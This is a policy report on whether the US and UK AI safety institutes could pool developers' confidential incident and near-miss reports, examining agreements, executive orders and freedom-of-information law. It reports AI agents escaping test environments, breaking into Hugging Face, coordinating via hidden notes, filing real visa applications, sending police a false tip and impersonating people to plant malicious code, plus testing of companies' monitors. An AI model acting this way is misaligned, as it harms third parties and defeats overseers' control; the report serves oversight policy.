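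Congress has funded CAISSI without writing its duties into law. Transformer points out that no federal official or AI company is legally obliged to listen to it. CAISSI seems to have tested one of two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, only days before the government restricted access to both, and its findings apparently had little influence on the decision.

The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee took up in June 2026, would give CAISSI a statutory basis and raise its funding to $20 million. It would also order a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST. A more ambitious draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the first bill would let CAISSI do much the same as now, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

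By December, stronger bills had followed these. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three, all still proposals: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a new regulator inside the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models.

A statute would protect CAISSI from a secretary who wanted to abolish it, and it could include an explicit duty to pool safety data. But the December bills could also make developers less willing to contribute, because a company that told CAISSI in confidence about a serious near miss would be telling the same department that decided whether its next model could go on sale. CAISSI would need to be separated from the regulator in its own department at least as firmly as NASA is from the FAA.

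### What five developers have agreed to

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements in August 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports a spokesperson as saying the two older agreements were continuing under updated memoranda of understanding. CAISI had renegotiated them to match Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan.

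NIST announced the main terms in May:

- CAISSI can evaluate models before the public gets them and go on studying them after release.
- Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so that evaluators can find out what a model is able to do even if the public version would refuse.
- Testing can take place in classified environments, which goes beyond the "unclassified evaluations" in the 2025 task list.
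- Evaluators from other agencies may take part. They give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISSI convenes.

By then CAISSI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased.

The companies are willing to trust CAISI with unreleased models that have no safeguards, which are at least as commercially sensitive as most incident reports. But an incident report carries a different risk because it records the company's own mistakes. A developer may be glad to have government experts test a model for dangerous abilities and still not want them to know that its engineers took a week to notice that a model had escaped.

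The May announcement says that the agreements "support information-sharing" but doesn't specify who shares with whom. It names two results, voluntary product improvements and a clear understanding within government of what AI can do. The first implies that CAISI tells developers what it found in their own models. The second implies that developers give information to CAISI, which passes it to other agencies. The announcement doesn't mention CAISI telling Google what it learned from OpenAI, even with OpenAI's name removed.

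CAISSI can use what it learns from one company's model when it tests another's. After 40 evaluations, its staff probably have a good idea of which weaknesses are common. If they put what they know into general guidance, every developer benefits a little. This by-product of testing is useful, but it depends on what a few evaluators happen to notice and covers only failures that show up in CAISSI's own tests.

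The agreements' legal form should not prevent data pooling. They are memoranda of understanding, which usually record what the parties intend to do and are hard to enforce in court, but airlines join ASIAS by signing the same kind of document. However, the airlines' memoranda limit what MITRE may do with their safety records, while the public descriptions of CAISI's agreements contain no promises about incident records.

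CAISI could ask for such terms. It has already renegotiated two of the agreements, and the May announcement says they were written to allow quick responses to advances in AI. Adding a clause on confidential incident reports, with a promise to share pooled findings in return, would require the consent of five companies but perhaps no new law. It would still not cover some important developers, such as Meta, which disclosed in August that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a safety test.

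Within a week of announcing the May agreements, the Commerce Department took the announcement off its website. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the link first led to an error page and later to CAISI's own site. Copies of the text survive, including OrangeSlices' *DOC NIST’s CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, on a site for government contractors. Transformer says that the department gave no explanation, and Khanna asked for one in his August letter. Removing the page doesn't cancel the agreements, but a company thinking of contributing to a pool would want public, stable terms, if only so that it could hold the government to them.

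### The June order and the unpublished framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating a second route for government testing, with security agencies in charge. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The NSA director then decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

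By its terms, the order does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval for new models. An earlier draft, which Trump declined to sign, would have allowed 90 days of access. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a note for clients of the law firm Skadden, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues observe that the order sets no penalty for staying out, but that companies which do so may find it harder to win government contracts. The order also creates a separate clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.

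CAISI has no guaranteed part in the reviews. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expected it to have a meaningful role because so much of the government's technical expertise is there. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

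The order's secrecy provisions would make it easier for a data pool to win developers' cooperation but harder for it to share what it learns. Government access comes with requirements on confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure, which should reassure a company that its rivals won't see its model. But classified findings can go only to people with security clearances, and Levi and colleagues advise developers to work out which of their staff will need them. If classified testing produced an important lesson, CAISSI might be unable to pass it to the engineers who run another company's test environments, even without naming the source.

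The order does not cover incident reporting. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the order does not mention the national "reporting and disclosure standard" for AI models that the administration had talked of exploring about six months earlier.

The details of the reviews were left to a framework the public has not seen. The White House said on 3 August that the framework was final, but did not disclose the document, the tests or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The next day officials presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. They did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so even those companies are mostly working from memory, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*.

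The known details come from people who were there or had spoken to those who were. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a risk to national security, but defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk". It appears to exclude models whose weights anyone can download. Officials from different agencies run the reviews. During a review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and the developer's employees may have only limited access.

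The government reportedly asked for models as close to launch as possible. That makes sense for judging whether a product is safe to release, but the review then starts after most of the development and testing is over. A reviewer who receives a finished model a month before launch might not hear that an earlier version had escaped its test environment months earlier.

Axios' sources said the final framework had no process for companies to report incidents publicly. It may have a confidential process that the sources did not mention. Still, a company cannot easily rely on a promise of confidentiality in a document it was not allowed to copy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington non-profit, objected that rules meant to protect the public don't work if only the companies know them. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who is usually sceptical of regulation, called the arrangement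 a "de facto licensing regime".

### Who heard about the Hugging Face breach?

In July 2026 an agent that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. The incident is a good test of the American reporting step because it was serious, involved a frontier developer with a CAISI agreement, and happened while the White House was writing its framework.

OpenAI seems to have learned of the escape from the public account by Hugging Face, the victim, which would mean it could not have reported the escape any earlier. The accounts by CNAS, Axios and Nolan don't mention a report from OpenAI to CAISI. The company may have made one privately, but no American law clearly required it to. Axios notes that Congress has never defined an AI incident or settled who should investigate one, and that the industry had no formal process of its own. The European Union's AI Act does require the makers of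 the most powerful models to report serious incidents to European regulators.

Other developers learned the details in August, when two OpenAI researchers, Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton, spoke at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. According to Nolan, they traced the incident to early May, when agents struggling with their tasks began leaving notes for one another inside OpenAI's systems, and this gradually grew into organised cooperation.

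Warning signs appeared for about two months before the breach. An aviation-style reporting scheme is meant to collect such signs, but OpenAI appears to have understood them only in hindsight. Even a strict duty to report cannot make a company report something it has not noticed, and a developer running thousands of agents may not notice a problem as quickly as pilots usually do.

Pooling might help with detection too. If another company had seen its agents leaving each other notes and had reported it in June, an intermediary could have told OpenAI what to look for. It is not known whether any company had. The evidence that developers make the same mistakes is better. Anthropic and then Meta disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during tests. In Meta's case, an outside testing firm, Irregular, had set up the environment wrongly. Irregular said this was the same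 type of error that Anthropic had disclosed a week before. An intermediary would look for this sort of pattern, but an early warning would have helped Meta only if Anthropic had found its own error in time.

### Reporting becomes "not optional"

Anthropic's next disclosure changed the government's position. In May and August 2026, a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a real State Department website when it was supposed to fill in a practice form. In July, a model had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September. It told the State Department on 8 October and the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force on AI, on 9 October. Philadelphia police complained that Anthropic had taken roughly two months to detect and report the false tip.

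The task force replied publicly the same day. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) prints the full statement, in which the task force demands that all AI companies immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair the harm. The task force says this process "is not optional" but cites no statute and names no penalty. As authority, it mentions itself and the voluntary accord that leading developers had signed with Trump in September.

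That is a stronger demand than any CAISI has made, and companies that depend on the government's goodwill may well obey it. It is aimed at incidents that have done harm or affected someone else's systems. An escape that ends inside the company's own network might count as an incident "involving their models", but the statement does not specifically mention near misses. It also demands full cooperation with law enforcement, which is unlikely to encourage companies to be frank about mistakes that no outsider has noticed.

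Anthropic reported to the affected department and to the White House, not to CAISI. A few days later the task force chose Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, to design a process for developers to report breaches and other incidents to federal officials. The next day NIST published its voluntary guidance, which has its own reporting channels. A developer with a near miss to report could therefore send it to NIST, the NSA or CISA under the guidance, or wait for Michael's process. There is not yet a single pool, and if developers divide their reports among several offices, each office will see fewer of the patterns.

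In November the task force tried to encourage reporting. 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site, cites an unnamed official's account of a White House meeting on 12 November. Task force officials reportedly told agencies that their old standards for acting against companies over cybersecurity incidents might be discouraging disclosure, and asked them to limit enforcement for at least 12 months. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) describes the same meeting as a discussion of how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks that use AI. The FAA made roughly the same bargain with pilots, limiting enforcement in return for reports. But a request to agencies at a closed meeting gives an AI company much less to rely on than the FAA's written conditions, which pilots can check in advance.

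### What the publication halt does to the return step

About a week after the June order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISSI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while the government implemented the order. According to Gizmodo's account of the report, the officials were increasingly worried that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISSI was expected to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies.

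The halt in publishing was not complete. In July NIST posted a joint assessment by CAISSI and AISI on its website. It found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, a Chinese model, did not stop the model from attempting offensive hacking. Khanna cited that assessment in his August letter, but he also complained that CAISSI had been blocked from publishing reports and, more specifically, that its latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship. In November the Associated Press still said CAISSI had stopped publishing its research.

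These accounts are consistent if officials held back reviews of American models but made an exception for a Chinese one, or for work done jointly with Britain. Either exception would do little to help American developers learn from each other's failures. The government has not published the instruction, so outsiders cannot be sure what it allows.

A pool such as ASIAS can work without publishing much. The reported halt applied to public reports, so CAISI could still send confidential bulletins to the companies that contribute. The halt would mainly hurt those outside the agreements, such as smaller developers and independent researchers, who have no other way to learn what CAISI has found.

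Publication also lets developers see what an institute does with its access. Transformer found that OpenAI's public documentation for GPT-5.6, and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable, listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISSI. CAISSI may have reported its findings privately, or they may have been classified. A company deciding whether to send CAISSI incident reports can't tell whether either happened, and has little evidence of what it would get in return.

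The greater risk is that officials could stop private bulletins as easily as they stopped public reports, because no law requires CAISSI to send findings to anyone. By October the White House was also planning to bring in three of the centre's senior officials, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). NASA can send an alert about a badly marked taxiway straight to the airport, but if CAISSI needed White House approval to warn developers about a common flaw in their test environments, the warning could easily arrive after the next escape.

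## What may the British institute do, and what do developers give it?

AISI has more staff and money than CAISSI and publishes much more of what it finds. Several developers let it test unreleased models, and it has also tested AI companies' internal monitoring systems. But it has no legal power to demand anything from developers, and their published agreements with the British government do not provide for incident reports.

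### A research team inside a ministry

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) aims to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It tests models, briefs British and allied policymakers, and carries out or funds research into safeguards. It says it has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing power. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a May 2026 New York Times article carried by The Star, reports that most staff can earn up to £145,000, a fraction of what some gave up at AI companies.

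AISI could afford a pool more easily than CAISSI. Croxton and colleagues proposed an incident hub for NIST, the cheapest version of which would cost $10 million a year. That would take about 11% of AISI's budget and all of CAISSI's annual appropriation.

Ministers decide what AISI does. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, he said the name reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse (Kyle, 2025). The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office, and ruled out work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said the institute's work would not otherwise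 change.

A study of how models escape from test environments would fit this remit, since AISI already researches how to keep control of autonomous systems. But a contributor might worry about AISI's link with the Home Office, which is responsible for the police, because a model that breaks into another company's computers may have involved its developer in a crime.

AISI has also moved closer to the prime minister. In September 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung, previously AISI's chief technology officer, would also advise the government's AI Taskforce on security. AISI's parent department may be changing too, and a developer would want to know which department would hold its reports. In October the AI minister's speeches were published under the name of a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science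 and Trade, but at the end of November AISI's website still listed it as part of DSIT.

### What AISI cannot demand

If AISI heard that a company's model had got out of its test environment, it could ask for the logs, but the company could legally refuse. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI relies on developers' goodwill even for access to models, and that only legislation could change this.

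NASA cannot make pilots report either, but those who do get some protection from the FAA's penalties. AISI cannot offer developers similar protection, because it has no penalties of its own to waive and could not promise that the police, a regulator or an American agency would waive theirs.

Developers' voluntary cooperation has been uneven. In 2024 a committee of MPs found that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, even though companies had agreed to this at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. The committee wanted the government to name any company that had refused, Rowe reports in *MPs on AI*. Access then improved. In July 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament that AISI was getting recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, according to eWeek. He did not name Meta or xAI.

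Two months later the White House interrupted this access by asking OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story, the aim was to make sure that American systems were secure before foreign partners saw them. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. The interruption lasted 17 days before the administration changed its mind, which The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) took as a sign of a softer stance on international safety work.

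Those were finished models, which the companies had been willing to share. If Washington made the same request about incident reports, some companies might be relieved. Most of the likely contributors are American. Even the memorandum with Google DeepMind, which is based in London, is formally with Google LLC of California.

### What the memoranda promise

DSIT has published a memorandum of understanding with each of the three developers on Narayan's list. They deal mostly with economic growth, public services and scientific research. All three are "voluntary, not legally binding", and they say little about safety data:

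- Anthropic, February 2025. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the company and AISI will "continue their research collaboration" to understand and reduce the security risks of AI. The only data that Anthropic specifically offers are from its Economic Index, which tracks how people use its models.
- OpenAI, July 2025. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) has a section on "technical information exchange". It says that OpenAI's partnership with AISI may expand to include "a new technical information sharing programme", but does not say what the programme would cover.
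- Google DeepMind, December 2025. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) goes furthest. The company promises "priority technical access" to its frontier models and more exchange of information about what they can do, including "emerging security risks". The agreement runs for 36 months.

An incident report might count as information about an emerging security risk, but none of the memoranda mentions incidents or near misses. They also have no rules for keeping a company's technical records confidential or for deciding what AISI may publish from them. The Google DeepMind memorandum requires both sides to obey privacy law and to sign a further agreement before they exchange personal data, but these terms protect individuals, and a developer would be more concerned about its trade secrets and reputation.

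Google DeepMind has a separate research memorandum with AISI. Isaac and Larter (2025) write in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* that it includes sharing "proprietary models, data and ideas" and publishing joint reports. Its main subjects are monitoring how models reason, their social and emotional effects, and their economic effects. In May 2026, Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* announced agreements with both institutes to test its models and assess their safeguards.

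The terms on which companies hand over unreleased models do not appear to be public. The published memoranda are "without prejudice to any binding agreements", which allows for separate contracts. A company would be unlikely to send AISI an unreleased model without written promises of secrecy. Any such contracts might already cover incident data, but other developers could not know that. In ASIAS, every airline knows that its competitors have agreed to the same rules on using the data. AISI would need similar common terms for a pool, even if it kept its testing contracts private.

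Sources differ on how much developers tell AISI about their work. AISI says its collaborations give it "privileged access to their development approaches", while the New York Times reported that AISI's researchers do not receive information about how leading models are trained and created. Both could be true if companies explain their methods in meetings but do not share the records. An intermediary would need those records to find out why a safeguard failed.

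### What AISI already gives back

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has come closest to a pooled finding in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. The report draws on two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems, and each model normally attempted each task ten times. AISI plots the results by date, with a line that follows the best score so far, which shows how fast the leading models are improving. In hacking, for example, the length of task the leading models could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. AISI says it did not set out to "benchmark or compare specific models or developers".

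AISI found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested, but the effort needed to find them varied enormously. Of two models released six months apart, one took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as the other for certain kinds of harmful request. Engineers with weak safeguards could learn from this that much stronger ones are possible. But the report's summary identifies neither model and does not explain how the stronger safeguards worked, so the engineers would have to work that out themselves.

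AISI could make such results more useful, without collecting any incident reports, by privately telling each developer how its safeguards compared with the average of the others. MITRE does something similar for airlines with its benchmarks. AISI already has the test results, though the developers' contracts might limit how it could combine them.

In other publications, the AI Security Institute (AISI) names the model. It reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. Rivals can use a finding this specific to check their own models, but the public also learns whose model misbehaved.

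AISI is free to do this with its own test results. If it did the same with a fault that a company had reported in confidence, other companies would stop reporting theirs. Even a strict rule against publishing might not be enough, because a tester who had read a company's incident reports would know what to look for in the next public test. AISI would probably have to give the pool its own staff and keep its files away from the evaluation teams. The drawback is that the evaluators are the people best able to understand the reports.

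AISI also gives developers private feedback. In spring 2026 its red team, the staff who attack models to find weaknesses, broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. Xander Davies, who leads the team, told the New York Times that AISI shares such results with the companies, which "try to fix it, report something back to us". So AISI hears about some attempted fixes, perhaps including some that failed. It can use that knowledge when testing another company's model, but that company doesn't get an account of what went wrong.

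The feedback sometimes goes beyond AISI and the developer. The UK government's *AI Security Institute* (2025), a factsheet on the Trends Report, says that AISI's findings also inform its work with national security partners and other countries. A contributor to a pool would need a promise that its reports would not be shared as widely.

In July 2026 AISI went beyond testing models and published early lessons from attacking frontier AI companies' internal monitors, the systems they use to watch what their own models are doing. Outsiders rarely see such safeguards, and AISI drew general lessons from testing them at more than one company. In October it published its view of the technical practices that frontier developers most urgently need. These publications already serve much of the purpose of a return step, but they don't include the companies' own records of incidents that happened when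 AISI was not there.

### AISI's own incident

AISI has reported an incident of its own. It ran 122 tests between 25 and 28 July 2026 and recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents in ten of them. Seventeen were by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It looked up the project's maintainers, invented identities and tried to persuade one of the maintainers to approve the code. eWeek reports that the attempt failed and that AISI found no real-world harm.

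The agents had internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the models' full abilities. It had disclosed all this by 6 August. In October it described changes to its test security, and then published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had pursued the attack.

Ideally, a developer contributing to a pool would also report what happened, why, and what it changed afterwards. AISI also reported its incident faster than Anthropic, which took roughly two months to detect and report its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police. AISI's staff have made such a mistake themselves, so they should understand other people's. But a company might hesitate to send its most sensitive records to an institute that recently lost control of agents on its own platform.

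### Joint work with the American centre

AISI and CAISSI can produce shared findings. In their joint assessment of July 2026, they tested the safeguards of the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found it less capable at hacking than the leading closed American models.

The assessment used the institutes' own test results. To compare Kimi K3 with American models, the institutes needed results for several companies' products, but no company had to give them a confidential account of its failures. The institutes' joint tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024 are a somewhat better precedent for a pool, because each developer let both governments examine its model before release.

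These tests followed an April 2024 agreement. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* said the institutes would develop "shared capabilities through information-sharing", joint work and staff exchanges. The two governments' later technology deal, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America* and the United Kingdom, focuses on measurement methods, model capabilities and staff exchanges. The published descriptions do not cover developers' incident records.

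A joint pool would suit American developers that already deal with both institutes, since they could write one report instead of two. But both governments would have to keep the promise of secrecy. If either passed a report to its law enforcement agencies, developers would probably stop trusting both.

### Will Britain make reporting compulsory?

Labour promised in its election manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", according to LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), but it was slow to act in office. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, answered for the government that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems "at the point of use". Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, gave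 much the same answer three months later when a peer asked about binding regulatory functions. Narayan was still defending this approach in the Commons in May 2026, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial intelligence*.

Under regulation at the point of use, a financial regulator, for example, supervises how a bank uses a model. This approach is poorly suited to incidents like the one at Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI was testing its models, before any customer was involved.

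On 8 July Narayan told Parliament that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach. In August he defended voluntary testing without ruling legislation out. In September he told MPs that AI agents had taken consequential actions their operators had not intended, in several cases reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*).

On 12 October, Narayan (2026) went further in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, saying, "We will legislate wherever necessary." The Cabinet Office announced the same day, in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), that the government would look at how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, and how to make sure that "lessons can be learned quickly". This is the closest the British government has come to proposing a way to report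 near misses.

The government plans to consider these measures through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and related rules, to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities. A duty written for that purpose might apply to a hospital that used an AI agent but not to the company that trained the agent. The government has said it will work out the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry out the measures. It has not said who would receive the reports, or whether developers would get any findings back.

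On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that developers should report incidents rapidly and that independent experts should check how they manage risks, perhaps from inside the companies (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, transcript). Burnham had just received a letter from AISI's directors warning that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. He presented four principles to start an international conversation before Britain's presidency of the G20, but did not announce a bill. He aimed to inform governments and the public, and none of the principles covered passing lessons from one developer to another.

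### Candour and goodwill

The case for keeping cooperation with the AI Security Institute (AISI) voluntary is that companies are more open with a body that cannot punish them. AISI's record gives this some support. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026, AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to get access for safety testing. AISI says that developers keep working with it because its evaluations are rigorous and reproducible. Developers might be more guarded when discussing weaknesses with it in private if it could also fine them.

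But most of this evidence is about testing, which gives a company free expert help and some public credit. A company that reports its own near miss gets neither unless AISI has something useful to send back. AISI does not appear to have asked developers for regular incident reports, so nobody knows how candid their reports would be.

Critics think the risks are too great to leave to the companies' discretion. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, oliritchie compares AI to an aircraft whose engineers think it has a one-in-five chance of crashing. He argues that a government would regulate the design of such a plane, not just its use. Liam Byrne, the MP who questioned Burnham in November, complained that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. A company that controls what an evaluator may publish can withhold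 the information other developers most need.

Legal powers would help AISI against a reluctant company, but they would have helped less in September, when the White House was asking OpenAI and Anthropic not to hand over their models. A British statute requiring them to do so would have forced them to choose between the two governments. Both companies are American, so Britain could not have been sure they would obey its law.

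Britain could also require developers to report serious harm to a regulator, while letting them report near misses to AISI voluntarily and in confidence. American aviation makes a similar distinction, since ASRS's protections do not cover accidents. The October announcement considers serious incidents and near misses together. If the eventual law directs reports of both to a cyber regulator, developers will have little reason to write a second, franker report for AISI.

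## Could the institutes keep the data from the public, enforcers and politicians?

If a developer told CAISSI or AISI in confidence that a model had escaped its test environment but stayed within the company's network, either institute would have fairly good legal grounds for refusing to show the report to a journalist. But under the laws and agreements that are public, neither could safely promise to keep it from a prosecutor, an intelligence agency or its own political superiors.

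### Public requests in the United States

Anyone can ask a federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). MITRE's aviation data are not subject to such requests because the FAA does not hold them. CAISI is part of an agency, so it would need a legal reason to withhold anything a developer sent it.

The likeliest reason is Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. An incident report would rarely be a trade secret, because courts in FOIA cases mostly keep that term for things like formulas and manufacturing processes. To withhold the report as confidential commercial information, according to the Department of Justice's guide to the exemption, CAISSI would have to show that:

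- the company has a commercial interest in the information;
- the information came from outside the federal government;
- the company normally keeps such information private, and has done so in this case;
- release would cause foreseeable harm, though courts disagree about what kind of harm counts.

A promise of confidentiality would help. In 2019 the Supreme Court left open whether the exemption requires one, but courts have since refused to protect information that the agency had said it might publish.

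The closest precedent comes from nuclear power. A non-profit institute set up by power companies had voluntarily given safety reports to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and a campaign group wanted to see them. In 1992 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that information given voluntarily is confidential if its owner would not normally release it to the public. The court also accepted that the reports were commercial, even though a non-profit had supplied them. An AI developer's voluntary incident report seems much like these reports.

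Reports that are mainly embarrassing are harder to withhold. One court held that damage to a company's reputation does not make information commercial. In 2021 a New York judge declined to treat details of Volkswagen's compliance programme as commercial, because the government had not shown that they were closely connected to matters such as sales or profits. Another judge said that records of medical emergencies on airliners would not ordinarily count as commercial, because the emergencies were chance events that happened to occur in flight. A model's escape during testing is more closely related to its developer's business than a passenger's illness is to an airline's, but CAISSI should still explain how each report could help a competitor.

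CAISSI's own test results have weaker protection. In 1969 a court ruled that the exemption did not cover the Veterans Administration's tests of hearing aids, because government staff had produced the data and the manufacturers had supplied only the hearing aids. Similarly, a developer supplies the model to CAISSI and federal evaluators produce the results. The exemption can still cover an agency's summary of what a company told it, or a figure calculated from company data. Pooled statistics would therefore probably be protected, but an analyst's independent view of why several safeguards failed might not be.

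The institutes might even have trouble keeping the names of contributing developers secret. In 2015 a judge let the Department of Homeland Security withhold the names of companies in a pilot security programme, because disclosure could have hurt them commercially. But in 2023 an appeals court found that the Justice Department had not adequately explained why the names of certain contractors were commercial information.

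Exemption 4 allows an agency to withhold information but does not require it to. That requirement comes mainly from the Trade Secrets Act, in Title 18 of the U.S. Code. The Act bars federal employees from disclosing, without legal authority, what they learn at work about a company's trade secrets, "processes, operations, style of work" or finances. Violators face a fine, up to a year in prison and the loss of their job. Courts in Washington, D.C., used to hold that the Act covered everything within Exemption 4. The Supreme Court widened the exemption in 2019, so the Act may no longer cover all of it.

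The Act could also make staff nervous about sending findings back to developers, because it applies to telling a competitor as well as telling the press. CAISSI would probably want each contributor's written consent before sharing findings based on that contributor's reports.

### The stronger American agreement

CAISI could offer more protection by signing a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract under which a federal laboratory and an outside partner contribute staff, equipment or other resources to joint research. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, the agency may not disclose confidential commercial information that it obtains from the partner. It may also withhold the results of the joint work from FOIA requests for up to five years, if they would have been confidential had the partner supplied them. The limit can rise to 30 years for technology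 that needs longer to reach the market.

The five-year rule would address the hearing-aid problem for long enough, since few details of a 2026 test environment will be worth much to a rival in 2031. But the rule uses Exemption 4's definition of confidential commercial information, so a CRADA would not protect an incident report from disclosure if a court decided that the report was embarrassing but not commercially confidential.

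It is unclear whether CAISI's testing agreements are CRADAs. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes evaluations and joint research, which a CRADA could cover, but does not identify the type of contract. A plain memorandum of understanding would not provide the extra protection.

### Public requests in Britain

AISI is part of a ministry, so the UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to it. When Parliament created the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a government-funded research body, in 2022, it left that agency outside the Act. It has not done the same for AISI. Four exemptions matter most:

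- Confidence (section 41) covers information that AISI obtained from someone else, if releasing it would be a breach of confidence for which that person could sue. The exemption is absolute, which means that the Act adds no public-interest test. However, a court hearing such a claim would itself ask whether the public interest justified disclosure.
- Commercial interests (section 43) covers trade secrets and information whose release would be likely to harm someone's business. This exemption has a public-interest test, so AISI must release the information unless the case for secrecy is stronger.
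- National security (section 24) has a public-interest test too. A minister can certify that the exemption is needed, but somebody still has to weigh the public interest.
- Security bodies (section 23) covers information that comes from, or relates to, agencies such as GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence service. It is absolute.

Section 41 would best protect a developer's report, and a written promise of secrecy would strengthen that protection. AISI could not use section 41 to withhold its own test results, because it did not obtain them from anyone else. It would need section 43 or 24 for those, and a requester who disagreed could appeal to the Information Commissioner and then to a tribunal.

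Under a public-interest test, the more dangerous a near miss was, the stronger the case for publishing it, and the more publication might harm the company that volunteered the information. AISI could reasonably argue that publication would stop developers from reporting and leave the public less safe, but a developer deciding whether to report could not be sure that this argument would succeed.

American law protects the data somewhat more strongly. Exemption 4 has no comparable balancing test, and staff who leak the data can be imprisoned under the Trade Secrets Act. Britain has no general counterpart to that Act. Its Official Secrets Act 1989 mainly covers defence, intelligence, foreign relations and crime, so an official who leaked an ordinary commercial report might lose their job without having committed an offence under it.

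### Can a report travel inside government?

Freedom of information laws govern what people outside government may see. They do not stop officials from sharing files with each other, which may concern developers more. A federal regulation bars the FAA from using pilots' confidential reports against them, with exceptions for crimes and accidents. No comparable rule appears to cover reports to CAISSI.

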